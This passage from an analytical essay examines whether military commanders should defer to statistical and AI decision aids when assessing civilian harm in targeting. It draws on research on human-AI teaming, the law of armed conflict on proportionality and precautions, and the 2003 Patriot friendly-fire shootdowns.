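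Recht argues that the result follows almost automatically from how researchers keep score. They judge each forecaster by an average over many cases. Suppose that a group of buildings look identical in the data, that a share *q* of them are barracks, and that a forecaster gives each the same probability *p* of being one. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so a lower score is better. The average for the group is:

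*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so the best possible forecast is the rate at which such buildings turn out to be barracks. If the rate is 97 per cent, a forecast of 0.97 scores 0.0291. An officer who lowers every forecast to 0.90 because war is uncertain scores 0.0340. This adjustment makes the forecasts worse because it isn't based on any information about which buildings are the exceptions.

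Experts also do worse than formulas because they are inconsistent. People are good at collecting evidence but less good at combining it, and an expert who sees the same file on two different days may weigh the facts differently. Dawes also described formulas that researchers had built only from an expert's past judgements. These often predicted better than the expert, because they kept the expert's usual weighting and dropped the variation from case to case. The Joint Chiefs want consistency too, and require all commands to apply their method in the same way. But consistency also spreads errors, so if the density table has the wrong figure for schools, the estimate will be wrong near every school.

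### What happens when people can overrule the model

A person makes the final decision with most military decision aids. The same was true of more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems reviewed in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Its measure, Hedges' *g*, gives the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

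People with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27) when people chose from a fixed set of options, as a commander does when approving or rejecting a strike.

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Where the AI was better, adding the person made the result worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54). Where the person was better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). In one set of experiments on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right about 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone reached 81 per cent and the two together 90 per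 cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

Newer research mostly supports the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated and self-updating successor to that review, covers far more experiments. Across 1,955 results, it found that people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also include the AI working alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35. That loss is bigger than in the 2024 review, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may not be real. The results also vary greatly between experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from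 2022 and 2023.

This part of the argument gets stronger as AI improves. As models outperform people at more tasks, there will be more decisions where giving a person the last word tends to make the answer worse. Objections based on the models' inaccuracy will therefore weaken over time. However, the experiments measured answers that researchers could mark right or wrong. They also compared average performance, and a commander may care more about avoiding a few terrible errors than about the average.

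### Conditions that targeting may not meet

Even if the model reads images and intercepted messages better than any analyst on the staff, its advantage depends on conditions that held in most of the research but may not hold in a war.

The case for trusting the model depends partly on future cases resembling past ones. Recht notes that statistical rules become less accurate over time, and that technology companies constantly retrain theirs while some medical risk scores stay in use for decades, although they stop working well within a few years. The distance a given bomb throws fragments changes little between wars, but a building's use can change overnight, as when displaced families move into a school.

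Such a change does not automatically favour the commander, whose experience also comes from the past. Recht accepts that when new cases are completely unlike the old ones, neither the expert nor the formula can predict reliably. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study in which people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks, using examples unlike the AI's training data. But the commander can order a new look at the school, which would replace old evidence and so help whether a person or a model interprets the result.

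A second condition is that someone finds out whether the forecasts were right. The parole board eventually learned who had reoffended, but the military often misses civilian deaths after a strike. It learns even less from strikes it refuses, because nobody may ever find out who was inside the building. The outcome data then comes mainly from buildings that staff already considered safe to hit, so a model trained on that data will be least reliable for doubtful buildings.

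People need this feedback as much as models do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that most of the experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as telling them the correct answers. When participants were told the answers, humans and AI together did somewhat better, though the evidence is tentative. The laboratory results may therefore understate what a commander could learn to add to the model's estimates. But a commander who seldom hears how strikes turned out, like the participants who weren't told the answers, has little chance to learn when the model is wrong.

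The research also mostly concerned people who were not trying to defeat the formula, whereas an enemy has good reason to try. If soldiers learn that a model recognises a barracks by its parked trucks, they can hide their trucks or park some beside an empty warehouse. They can deceive human analysts too, but because a model is consistent, a trick that works on one building will probably work on every similar building it assesses. The model's average accuracy last month is then a poor guide to its accuracy next month, and its errors may all be in the same direction.

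Finally, there must be an agreed outcome to predict. Meehl limited his claim to questions with a short list of possible outcomes, and thought experts indispensable for open-ended ones. The number of people in a building has a correct value, even if nobody in the headquarters knows it. But military lawyers and commanders disagree about whether those people's deaths would be excessive, and nobody can observe the answer afterwards to score the forecasts. A model can learn to predict what a panel of officers would say, which might be useful, but that is a prediction of their opinion rather than of whether the deaths would be excessive.

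### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to following the formula. Suppose a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put his chance of going near zero, while a formula that doesn't account for broken legs still gives 90 per cent.

In targeting, the equivalent of the broken leg might be washing on the roof of a supposed barracks, or a neighbour's phone call about a family that arrived last night. Such facts may be too rare for a model to have learned what they mean, or may never reach it. A more capable model reduces the problem by taking in more kinds of evidence, although it still cannot use a phone call that nobody has entered. Recht observes that software could barely read printed characters when Meehl looked back on his book in 1986, whereas language models can now process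 whole medical records.

Bishop and Trout's *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* states the main finding as a "Golden Rule": statistical rules are at least as reliable as experts when both use the same evidence. A person who knows about the leg has more evidence than the formula, and the research did not compare the two under that condition. Under the rule, then, the commander should not reinterpret the model's evidence by instinct, but the rule does not settle whether the commander should look for more evidence.

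Meehl replied that people see "broken legs", or reasons to overrule the formula, too often. An expert who thinks a case is an exception may be right, but we can count how often such judgements are correct. If the expert's exceptions do worse than the formula, we should ignore them. Without that count, a commander cannot tell whether an instinct is useful or only seems so because they remember a lucky guess.

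The reply is a good one, but its strength depends on what we count. In an invented example, a model labels 1,000 buildings as barracks. It is right about 970, and the other 30 house civilians. An officer reviews them all and catches 20 of the 30 mistakes, but also rejects 97 real barracks. The officer's changes reduce the number of correct decisions from 970 to 893, and only 20 of the officer's 117 objections, or 17 per cent, are correct. If accuracy is the measure, the commander should ignore this officer.

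Yet the officer's objections are useful even though five out of six are wrong, because another look at those buildings is most likely to save lives. Before the review, each building had a 3 per cent chance of housing civilians. After it, the chance is 17 per cent for the buildings the officer objects to and about 1 per cent for the rest. If there is time for a drone to check the 117 buildings the officer objected to, the commander may be able to avoid the 20 mistakes and still strike most of the 97 barracks.

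### Estimating and deciding

If there is no time to check, the commander must choose with the information available. Let *W* be the number of real barracks that the commander would leave standing to avoid one mistaken strike on civilians. Measured in barracks left standing, the costs are:

- strike all 1,000 buildings: 30*W*
- strike only the 883 that the officer accepts: 10*W* + 97
- strike none: 970

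If *W* is below about 5, the commander should ignore the officer and strike them all. Between about 5 and 87, following the officer is best, although it lowers the number of correct decisions. Above about 87, the commander should strike none. Better data could change the 30, the 10 and the 97, but data about buildings can't determine *W*. The right value also differs between strikes, since striking a barracks whose soldiers are about to attack a town matters more than striking one that is half empty.

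The fourth premise of the argument for deference is therefore only partly true. Judging the likelihood and size of a harm is a matter of prediction, and the case for trusting the model to predict is strong. A commander who only has a feeling that the estimate is too high should not lower it. If the commander learns that a family has moved in, staff should update the occupancy figure and rerun the estimate, rather than the commander adding a few casualties by instinct. The commander then supplies the new fact, and the model combines it with the others.

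Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which designers decide beforehand which parts of a task the AI does better and assign it only those parts. Only three of the experiments they reviewed tried this. On average, the combination did better than either the human or the AI alone (*g* = 0.22), but with so few results the difference could easily be due to chance.

Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that people understand and respond to situations in ways that cannot be reduced to rules. If these abilities could be reduced to rules, they add, engineers would probably have built them into the machines. Machine learning weakens this inference, because a model learns patterns that no programmer has written down. In one of their examples, a system flags an unarmed man as a threat, and the person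 reviewing the video sees that he has no weapon. A second model might also detect this, perhaps more reliably than a tired officer.

Wood and Rebera are more convincing when they distinguish whether a target may be attacked from whether it should be. However accurately a system identified people as enemy soldiers, the identification would not settle whether that is a reason to kill them now.

Software can still recommend a choice once someone has set the weights. With *W* fixed at 20, a program could compare the three options above and propose following the officer. It would do the arithmetic more reliably than a commander under pressure. But whoever chose 20 has made part of the commander's decision in advance, as the French defence staff do when they choose between 0.1 and 10 per cent. A commander who follows the recommendation without knowing the value of *W* cannot tell whether that value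 suits this target.

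## What the law asks the commander to judge

The law of armed conflict limits how much civilian harm a commander may accept for a military gain, so nobody who sets such a weight may choose it freely. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) examine these rules in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, particularly what a commander should do when the facts are unclear.

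### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The rule of distinction (Article 48) requires the parties to a war to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A barracks that the army left years ago may fail both tests. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. In case of doubt, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use.

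The proportionality rule (Article 51(5)(b)) covers harm the attacker foresees but does not intend. It prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries, damage to civilian objects or a combination of these that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Because the rule concerns what the attacker expects, the actual death toll does not by itself determine whether the attack was lawful. The ICRC's commentary on the treaty explains "concrete and direct" as substantial and relatively close, so a vague hope that the war will go better does not count.

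Article 57 sets out the precautions. In summary, an attacking force must:

- take constant care in all its operations to spare civilians and civilian objects
- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that no other rule protects it
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians
- refrain from any attack expected to cause excessive harm
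- cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection or that the harm would be excessive
- give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit
- choose, among objectives that offer a similar advantage, the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least.

A strike can be proportionate and still break the rules on precautions. Suppose an attack this afternoon would probably kill nine civilians, which would not be excessive given the target's importance. If the same attack at midnight would kill nobody and achieve just as much, the commander must wait. A commander who checks only whether the estimated harm is acceptable would not consider whether it could be avoided. Dorsey (2026), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, therefore argues that commanders must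 exhaust the precautions before and during any assessment of proportionality.

In the barracks case, the estimate of one civilian casualty is evidence about proportionality, and comparing it with the estimates for other bombs helps the commander choose a weapon. The estimate doesn't help with distinction, because it assumes that the barracks was correctly listed as a target.

### Which states the rules bind

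The treaty binds the states that have ratified it, including Britain since 1998 and France since 2001. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but they are still subject to customary international law, the practices that states generally follow and accept as legally required. According to Schmitt and Schauss, the United States generally accepts the Protocol's targeting rules as customary law.

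The Pentagon does not regard the last duty in the list above, choosing the least dangerous of several similar objectives, as customary law. In the 2016 edition of its law of war manual, it also denied that customary law required a presumption of civilian status in case of doubt. It revised that passage in 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available indicates that they are military objectives.

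Most of the Protocol applies only to wars between states and some wars of national liberation. For wars against armed groups, the equivalent rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions come mainly from customary law. The law therefore differs less between countries than one would expect from the list of ratifications, and none of the differences would let a commander attack without considering these rules.

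### The reasonable military commander

The treaty does not define "excessive" or specify whose opinion counts. A committee faced both problems when it reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the UN court for crimes committed in the Yugoslav wars. The committee thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to give the same relative values to military advantage and civilian harm. In its *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000), it suggested that the values should be those of the "reasonable military commander".

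In 2003, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) set out a test for proportionality in its trial judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. The test is whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

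An honest mistake can therefore be lawful. The ICTY committee cited the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who laid waste to the Norwegian province of Finnmark during the Second World War. A tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of wanton devastation, finding that he may have been wrong to think the destruction militarily necessary but had not committed a crime. Similarly, a commander who relies sensibly on a casualty estimate does not break the law just because the estimate turns out to be too low.

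The Galić test covers the use of information as well as its availability. If a commander never looks at the drone video on the next screen, the judges would still ask what a reasonable person would have done with it. The committee also expected commanders to set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence, and to direct their forces to use the technical means available to identify targets. It called the duty to verify "high but not absolute" and left commanders some discretion over which resources to use and how.

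The committee added that precautions that work in a very high percentage of cases are not necessarily inadequate just because they fail in a few. Defenders of a well-tested aid could use this argument, since no method of verification is perfect. But they would first have to show how often the aid had been right, and armed forces seldom have that record for casualty estimates. The argument also does not excuse a failure that someone could have caught.

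A criminal conviction requires more than an unreasonable decision. The Galić judges required proof that the accused launched the attack wilfully, knowing of circumstances that gave rise to an expectation of excessive casualties. The committee, discussing unlawful attacks in general, had required intention or recklessness and said simple negligence was not enough. Many careless decisions would therefore violate the duty of precaution without being war crimes.

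### Whether proportionality can be computed

Most lawyers who write on the subject say a program could not work out whether an attack was proportionate, even if it had accurate estimates of the civilian harm and the military effect. Some of their reasons are stronger than others.

One reason is that the rule requires commanders to compare unlike things. A child's life and the loss of an enemy radio station have no common unit, and delegates at the conference that drafted the Protocol objected to the rule on these grounds. Yet commanders make such comparisons whenever they approve or refuse a strike that may kill civilians. A program could make them too if someone gave it a rate for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, but the treaty contains no such rate. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, a political scientist who has tested experts on this question, calls the missing number a coefficient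 in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* and concludes that nobody can say what it should be.

The word "excessive" does not supply that number either, because it expresses a value judgement. Schmitt and Schauss agree with a group of experts who interpret the word as a "significant imbalance" between harm and advantage. Under this interpretation, harm slightly greater than the advantage is not excessive, but someone must still decide which imbalances are significant.

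Military advantage also depends on context. Destroying a command post achieves little if the enemy has a backup, and attacking troops who are fleeing in disorder is usually worth less than attacking troops who are firing at you. This is the weakest reason not to rely on the aid alone, because a capable model might track the enemy's backups better than a tired staff. But the value of a strike depends on what the commander plans to do next, so the model would need as input the plan and how much the commander cares about each part of it.

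The most durable reason not to rely solely on a decision aid is that a person must answer for the decision, however accurate the aid becomes. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that the law requires individuals to determine whether the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out are lawful, and that they remain accountable for those determinations. A commander who has to justify killing nine people must be able to explain why nine was not excessive. Citing a program's rating of the strike as acceptable does not explain this unless the commander also knows how the program weighed the deaths and agrees with that weighing.

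None of this prevents commanders from using numbers, and states already do. The number of people in a building is a question of fact, and the law requires commanders to form a view of it. The French staff's acceptable probabilities and the American casualty cut-off value are also numbers, although they do not define what is lawful. A program could even recommend whether to strike, but the law would still require the commander to examine the reasons for the recommendation, not just the result, and to make the legal judgement.

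Dorsey worries that this line will not hold in practice. She traces "quantification logics", her term for turning complex legal and ethical judgements into numerical models, back to the Vietnam War. There, the US military used the Hamlet Evaluation System to score its progress in the countryside by measures such as enemy presence and government control. The scores relied on subjective reports, some of them manipulated, and gave a poor picture of what was happening. She argues that AI decision-support systems continue this habit at greater speed. Officers may start to treat a strike as lawful because it has a low number, and to see some civilian harm as normal.

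Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, make a similar argument from reports of Israel's use of AI since October 2023. They argue that a system that identifies, selects and nominates targets can restrict people's role in legally significant decisions even if a person approves every strike, and they therefore dispute the common view that such systems merely assist people. Both articles identify a plausible danger, but neither history nor a case study can show how often a number changes an officer's judgement.

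### How far experts agree

One experiment tested this and a more basic assumption behind the case for human judgement, that experienced people can apply the rule consistently. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and two colleagues questioned 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. They published the results in a law journal as *Unreliable protection* (2020). Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel also describe the experiment in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (2019).

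Each participant read about two attacks, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small air base, and learned that no other way of achieving the same result would cause less harm. Those who considered the target legitimate then said how many civilian deaths would be acceptable. They could answer none, almost any number or a specific maximum, or say that they had no reasoned answer. The researchers varied the order of the two attacks, whether each had already happened, and whether participants first considered a strike that would kill 30 civilians. The table gives the maximums that participants named.

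| Group | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Air base: median | Air base: middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| US public | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

Even with the highest and lowest quarters of the answers removed, one officer might accept 30 deaths at the headquarters and another 200. The researchers divided the range of the remaining answers by the median, and suggested that a result above 1 meant too little agreement. For the headquarters, the result was 1.15 among academics from outside the United States and 5.43 among American officers. Combat experience made no real difference among the officers, nor did field among the academics. The American experts and officers tended to accept more deaths than the others.

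The answers still followed a pattern. Academics and officers mostly avoided the two extreme options, and on average each person accepted more deaths for the more valuable target. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an earlier experiment with 331 legal experts, also found that judgements about the proportionality of targeted killings responded to relevant facts. The experts seem to understand what the rule is about but disagree on how many deaths a given target justifies.

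Mentioning 30 deaths influenced the answers of the academics and the public, but the researchers found no such effect among the officers. This is mildly reassuring for armed forces that show casualty figures to commanders. But the experiment only mentioned the number in a question, and an official limit or a figure from a trusted system might have more influence.

The experiment has limits because the 66 academics and 99 officers who named a number for the headquarters had only a short description and could not consult a lawyer or colleagues. They may also have disagreed about the value of the headquarters rather than the value of the lives. In a response published with the study, the legal scholar Amichai Cohen argues that the proportionality rule was never meant to produce a number. He thinks it protects civilians mainly by making commanders gather intelligence, plan carefully, warn civilians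 and investigate afterwards. He notes that in the few international convictions for breaching proportionality, the accused had also failed to take precautions, and that no court had convicted anyone for excessive harm alone.

Even so, the results weaken the argument that a human commander is a reliable safeguard, which assumes that people are good at weighing lives against military advantage. Whether a strike with 100 expected deaths goes ahead may depend on who is on duty. A program would apply the same exchange rate between lives and military advantage every time, but if its designers took that rate from officers' past answers, the rate would depend on which country's officers they asked. Because the officers disagree, their answers don't show which rate is correct.

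The researchers point out that the experts agree when the harm is very small or very large compared with the military value. Few people would think one civilian death excessive in a strike on a barracks full of soldiers about to attack. The weighing is easy in such a case, so the lawfulness of the strike depends almost entirely on whether the estimate and the listing are right.

### What computer outputs may do

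The ICRC accepts that commanders can and sometimes should use AI decision-support systems. It notes that commanders in some states already use computerised estimates of civilian casualties as one source of information in assessing proportionality. It also suggests using these systems specifically to protect civilians, such as by tracking where they are or recognising the emblems on hospitals. However, it says that outputs "can inform but must not displace the need for legal determinations". It calls someone who launches an attack based solely on an output a "human rubber stamp", because that person has not considered all the information reasonably available.

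This position rules out the aid as the commander's only input. It also seems to rule out reading everything but following the aid every time, since a commander who does that is no longer making the determination. It does allow the commander to rely on a single source for a technical component. The ICRC recommends designing systems so that users can challenge an output, and restricting each system to tasks and settings for which it has been rigorously tested. These recommendations are not binding on states, but the ICRC derives its central point from binding duties.

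Article 36, a campaign group named after the Protocol's rule on reviewing new weapons, makes a stricter proposal. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) call for new international rules to prevent AI systems from being the "primary basis" for life and death decisions. Until such rules exist, they want states to stop using AI to recommend targets. They argue that the technology has so far coincided with more attacks and little human evaluation, and that hypothetical benefits should not outweigh the harm civilians have actually suffered.

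Suppose a model finds a missile launcher among thousands of images, and an analyst then confirms it on live video. The model is not the sole basis for the strike, but it may be the primary one, since nobody would have looked there without it. A ban on primary reliance would be harder to evade with a token human check than a ban on sole reliance, but it would require a way to measure how much each source contributed. It would also apply only to AI, so a commander could still rely just as heavily on a printed worksheet with worse information.

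Both positions face a legal objection. If commanders must do everything feasible to verify a target, refusing to use a better aid could violate that duty. Suppose a model detects families in buildings that analysts keep listing as empty. A commander who leaves it switched off out of a general distrust of machines would have to explain why using it was not feasible. The ICTY committee's requirement to use available technical means supports this objection, although the committee allowed commanders enough discretion that they need not use every tool they have. But the duty is a reason to add the model to the other sources. It is a reason to drop one of them only if using that source makes the result worse or takes time the commander does not have.

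### How much doubt is too much

The Protocol requires an attacker to presume civilian status in case of doubt, but does not specify how much doubt. If any doubt were enough, almost no attack would be lawful. Britain's military manual applies the presumption only when there is "substantial doubt", and adds that the presumption does not override the duty to protect one's own troops. Positive identification requires "reasonable certainty", which is no more precise. Schmitt and Schauss regard positive identification as an operational standard, and warn that the word "positive" wrongly suggests that the law sets a fixed level of certainty.

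In their view, the certainty a commander needs depends on what is at stake. The more valuable the target, the more uncertainty a commander may accept. They express this as a comparison:

value of the desired effect × chance of achieving it > weight of the unintended harm × chance of causing it

The chance of achieving the effect is the chance that the target is correctly identified, multiplied by the chance that the attack destroys it and by how closely its destruction is linked to the desired effect. The chance of causing the harm is the chance that the target is misidentified, multiplied by the chance that the attack destroys whatever is really there.

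To see what this implies, suppose that the bomb would destroy the supposed barracks whoever is inside, and that destroying a real barracks would certainly achieve the desired effect. With a 3 per cent chance of misidentification, the comparison becomes:

value × 0.97 > weight × 0.03

The commander may then attack if the harm from a mistake would be less than about 32 times the value of a successful strike. If destroying a real barracks had only an even chance of achieving the intended effect, the limit would fall to about 16 times that value.

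Schmitt and Schauss insist that the formula should not be applied mechanically, because its values cannot be measured. It is useful for showing what a commander has to consider, and an AI label with a confidence score covers only one of those things. But the formula is too permissive for very valuable targets. If a successful strike were worth ten times the harm from a mistake, the formula would allow an attack with only a 10 per cent chance that the target was real. Schmitt and Schauss do require more than speculation, but that is a low minimum for a building that is probably full of civilians. The legal philosopher Adil Haque, whose work they discuss, requires the evidence that a target is lawful to clearly outweigh the evidence that it is not, and raises the standard further as the stakes require. His approach fits the presumption of civilian status better.

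Uncertainty also affects how civilians near a real target are counted. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a bus with 40 passengers will be passing when the bomb lands. Schmitt and Schauss would multiply the harm by its probability, which gives four expected deaths. One group of experts on air warfare would count harm only if it was more likely than not, so they would exclude the passengers. Most of the experts who drafted a manual on cyber warfare rejected discounting. They would count harm in full if it was reasonably expected and exclude it if it was speculative. Depending on the rule and how it is applied, the estimate could be 0, 4 or 40 deaths. A commander who receives only a total needs to know which rule produced it.

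### When relying on an aid stops being reasonable

Relying on a decision aid is easiest to defend when the aid has been tested on the question at hand, its information is recent, no other source contradicts it, and the commander has little time to look further. Reliance becomes less reasonable as these conditions fail, and it is hard to defend once the commander has relevant information that the aid has not used.

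In a harder version of the barracks case, the estimate is still one casualty and the database still lists a barracks. Eight minutes before the trucks leave, a junior analyst tells the commander that she thinks she saw children's bicycles by the gate in yesterday's video. She cannot find the frame, nobody else remembers it, and she has been in the job three weeks.

Her doubt is unverified, but it is still part of the information available. The low estimate does not resolve it, because she is questioning the listing. The commander should first ask exactly what she saw and whether anyone has looked at the gate since, which takes less than a minute. If a drone can film the courtyard in four minutes, another look is feasible, and the commander has a legal duty to take it unless the delay would create a serious danger.

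If no drone is available, the commander has to judge how much weight to give the doubt. If objections like hers are right about as often as those of the officer in the previous section, the chance of a mistake rises from 3 to 17 per cent, and the limit in the comparison above falls from about 32 to about 5. A reasonable commander might still strike if the soldiers were leaving to attack a town, but not if they were only moving to another depot.

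Staffs always have doubts, and an enemy would benefit if every doubt stopped an attack. The law does not give a junior analyst a veto, and after hearing her doubts the commander may reasonably conclude that she has confused two buildings. Dismissing her because the decision aid shows a low risk is different, even if the decision is the same, because the commander has not considered her information.

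If the commander struck and the building turned out to be full of families, a war crimes conviction would be unlikely, because one unverified remark would hardly prove that the commander knew of circumstances making excessive casualties likely. A separate question would be whether the commander had done everything feasible to verify the target, which would depend on what happened in those eight minutes.

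The analyst might also have said nothing. Staff who learn that a low estimate ends the discussion will keep their doubts to themselves, and the commander can truthfully say that no contrary information was available. But commanders are responsible for how their headquarters collects and evaluates intelligence, so a commander who has discouraged staff from raising doubts cannot easily rely on that defence.

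## Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control

A doubt like the junior analyst's can stop a strike only if someone can act on it in time. That depends partly on whether the strike waits for a person. Under human-in-the-loop control, the system does not strike until a person approves. Under human-on-the-loop control, it proceeds unless a supervising person stops it. A fully autonomous weapon needs neither approval nor supervision. Pentagon policy uses other names, which Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches to these terms.

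| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Closest Pentagon category |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | No attack takes place | Semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected |
| Human-on-the-loop | The attack goes ahead, although the person could have stopped it | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon |
| Fully autonomous | The attack goes ahead with nobody supervising | Autonomous weapon |

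If the commander in the barracks case is still questioning the analyst when the trucks start to leave, the strike does not happen under in-the-loop control but goes ahead under on-the-loop control.

The same weapon can often operate with a human either in the loop or on the loop. The defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", and they can carry out a whole mission autonomously. But according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. An order or a software setting could change that without modifying the drone. Fully autonomous attacks may already be happening. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Its operators had programmed it to fly to the area, and its onboard AI reportedly chose what to hit, according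 to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), which cites the New York Times.

With a decision aid, a person always has to act before an attack, so that person is formally in the loop even if approval has become routine. But if an officer receives 1,000 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong, and approves them all, the attacks will hit the same 30 wrong targets as they would if the software fired by itself.

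Refusing some recommendations does not prove that an officer is in control either. An officer who refused one in ten at random would stop 3 of the 30 wrong strikes and 97 of the 970 right ones. Of the 900 strikes that went ahead, 27 would be wrong, which is still 3 per cent. The approval step lowers this error rate only if the officer is more likely to refuse a wrong recommendation than a right one.

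The officer can also refuse only the options the software shows. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, describes a "triage trap", in which the software's ranking determines which options a commander sees. If the software leaves out a less harmful option, the commander cannot choose it.

### What real approval requires

The law assumes that the people who decide on attacks have the training, information, time and procedures to exercise judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). For an approval to be more than a formality, the person giving it needs, at a minimum, information that does not come from the aid, enough time, competence, and authority to refuse without penalty.

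Independent information matters because a confidence score or written explanation from the aid comes from the same source as its estimate. Live video or a call to troops near the target could contradict the aid's estimate. But independence is a matter of degree. An analyst who checks a building on video after the software has labelled it a barracks has new evidence, but the label has already suggested what to look for.

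The reviewer needs enough time to obtain and consider that information, not just to read the recommendation. If a drone takes four minutes to reach the courtyard, a three-minute review cannot include its pictures.

Competence includes knowing how the aid tends to fail. An approving officer does not need to understand the mathematics of a neural network, but should know, for example, that the model is unreliable on buildings that have recently changed use. Someone must also be able to interpret the independent evidence. An artillery officer may be excellent at matching weapons to targets but unable to tell a barracks from a school in a satellite image.

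Commanders nearly always have formal authority to refuse a strike. But if their superiors judge them by the number of targets they hit, or ask them to justify refusals and never approvals, they are under pressure to approve. Armed forces cannot remove that pressure altogether, since a commander who lets a missile launcher escape should have to explain why. They can, however, ask commanders to justify approvals as well as refusals, and accept reasonable doubt as a good reason for refusing.

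A person who lacks one of these things cannot make up for it with more of another. An expert with an hour but no independent information can only reread the recommendation. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to time-critical defences. Five seconds might prevent some reflexive approvals, but in 2003 the crew of a Patriot air-defence battery had about a minute and still shot down an allied aircraft.

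### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the United States and its allies deployed about 60 Patriot batteries, mainly to shoot down ballistic missiles. On 22 March 2003, one of them shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Another later shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing its pilot. In a third incident, a battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed the battery's radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

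The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, investigated how the Patriot system had performed. The software had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The board described the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and found that crews had been trained to trust the software. A heavy missile attack would require such a design, but in 30 days the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

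The high proportion of friendly aircraft helps explain how a system that was rarely wrong could still be dangerous. The batteries fired on two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,500 sorties. They fired on only nine enemy missiles, so two of the 11 engagements the board describes, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. A crew that judged the software by how seldom it misidentified a passing aircraft would have trusted its attack warnings far too much.

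The board's public summary does not specify whether the crews ordered these launches or failed to stop them. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that, in the Tornado case, the launch crew had 60 seconds to decide whether the approaching dot was a bomber or a missile. That suggests a person chose to fire, so the crew may well have been in the loop for that launch, even though the protocol was largely automatic.

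Either way, the crews had little independent information. According to MIT Technology Review, the Patriot's control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. The electronic system that aircraft use to identify themselves as friendly performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. US Central Command blamed a fault in the Tornado's transponder, according to Aviation Week's *Aerospace Daily & Defense Report*. Crews might have corrected the mistake with data from other radars, but the Defense Science Board found that the communication links were inadequate and that a battery could be "very much alone".

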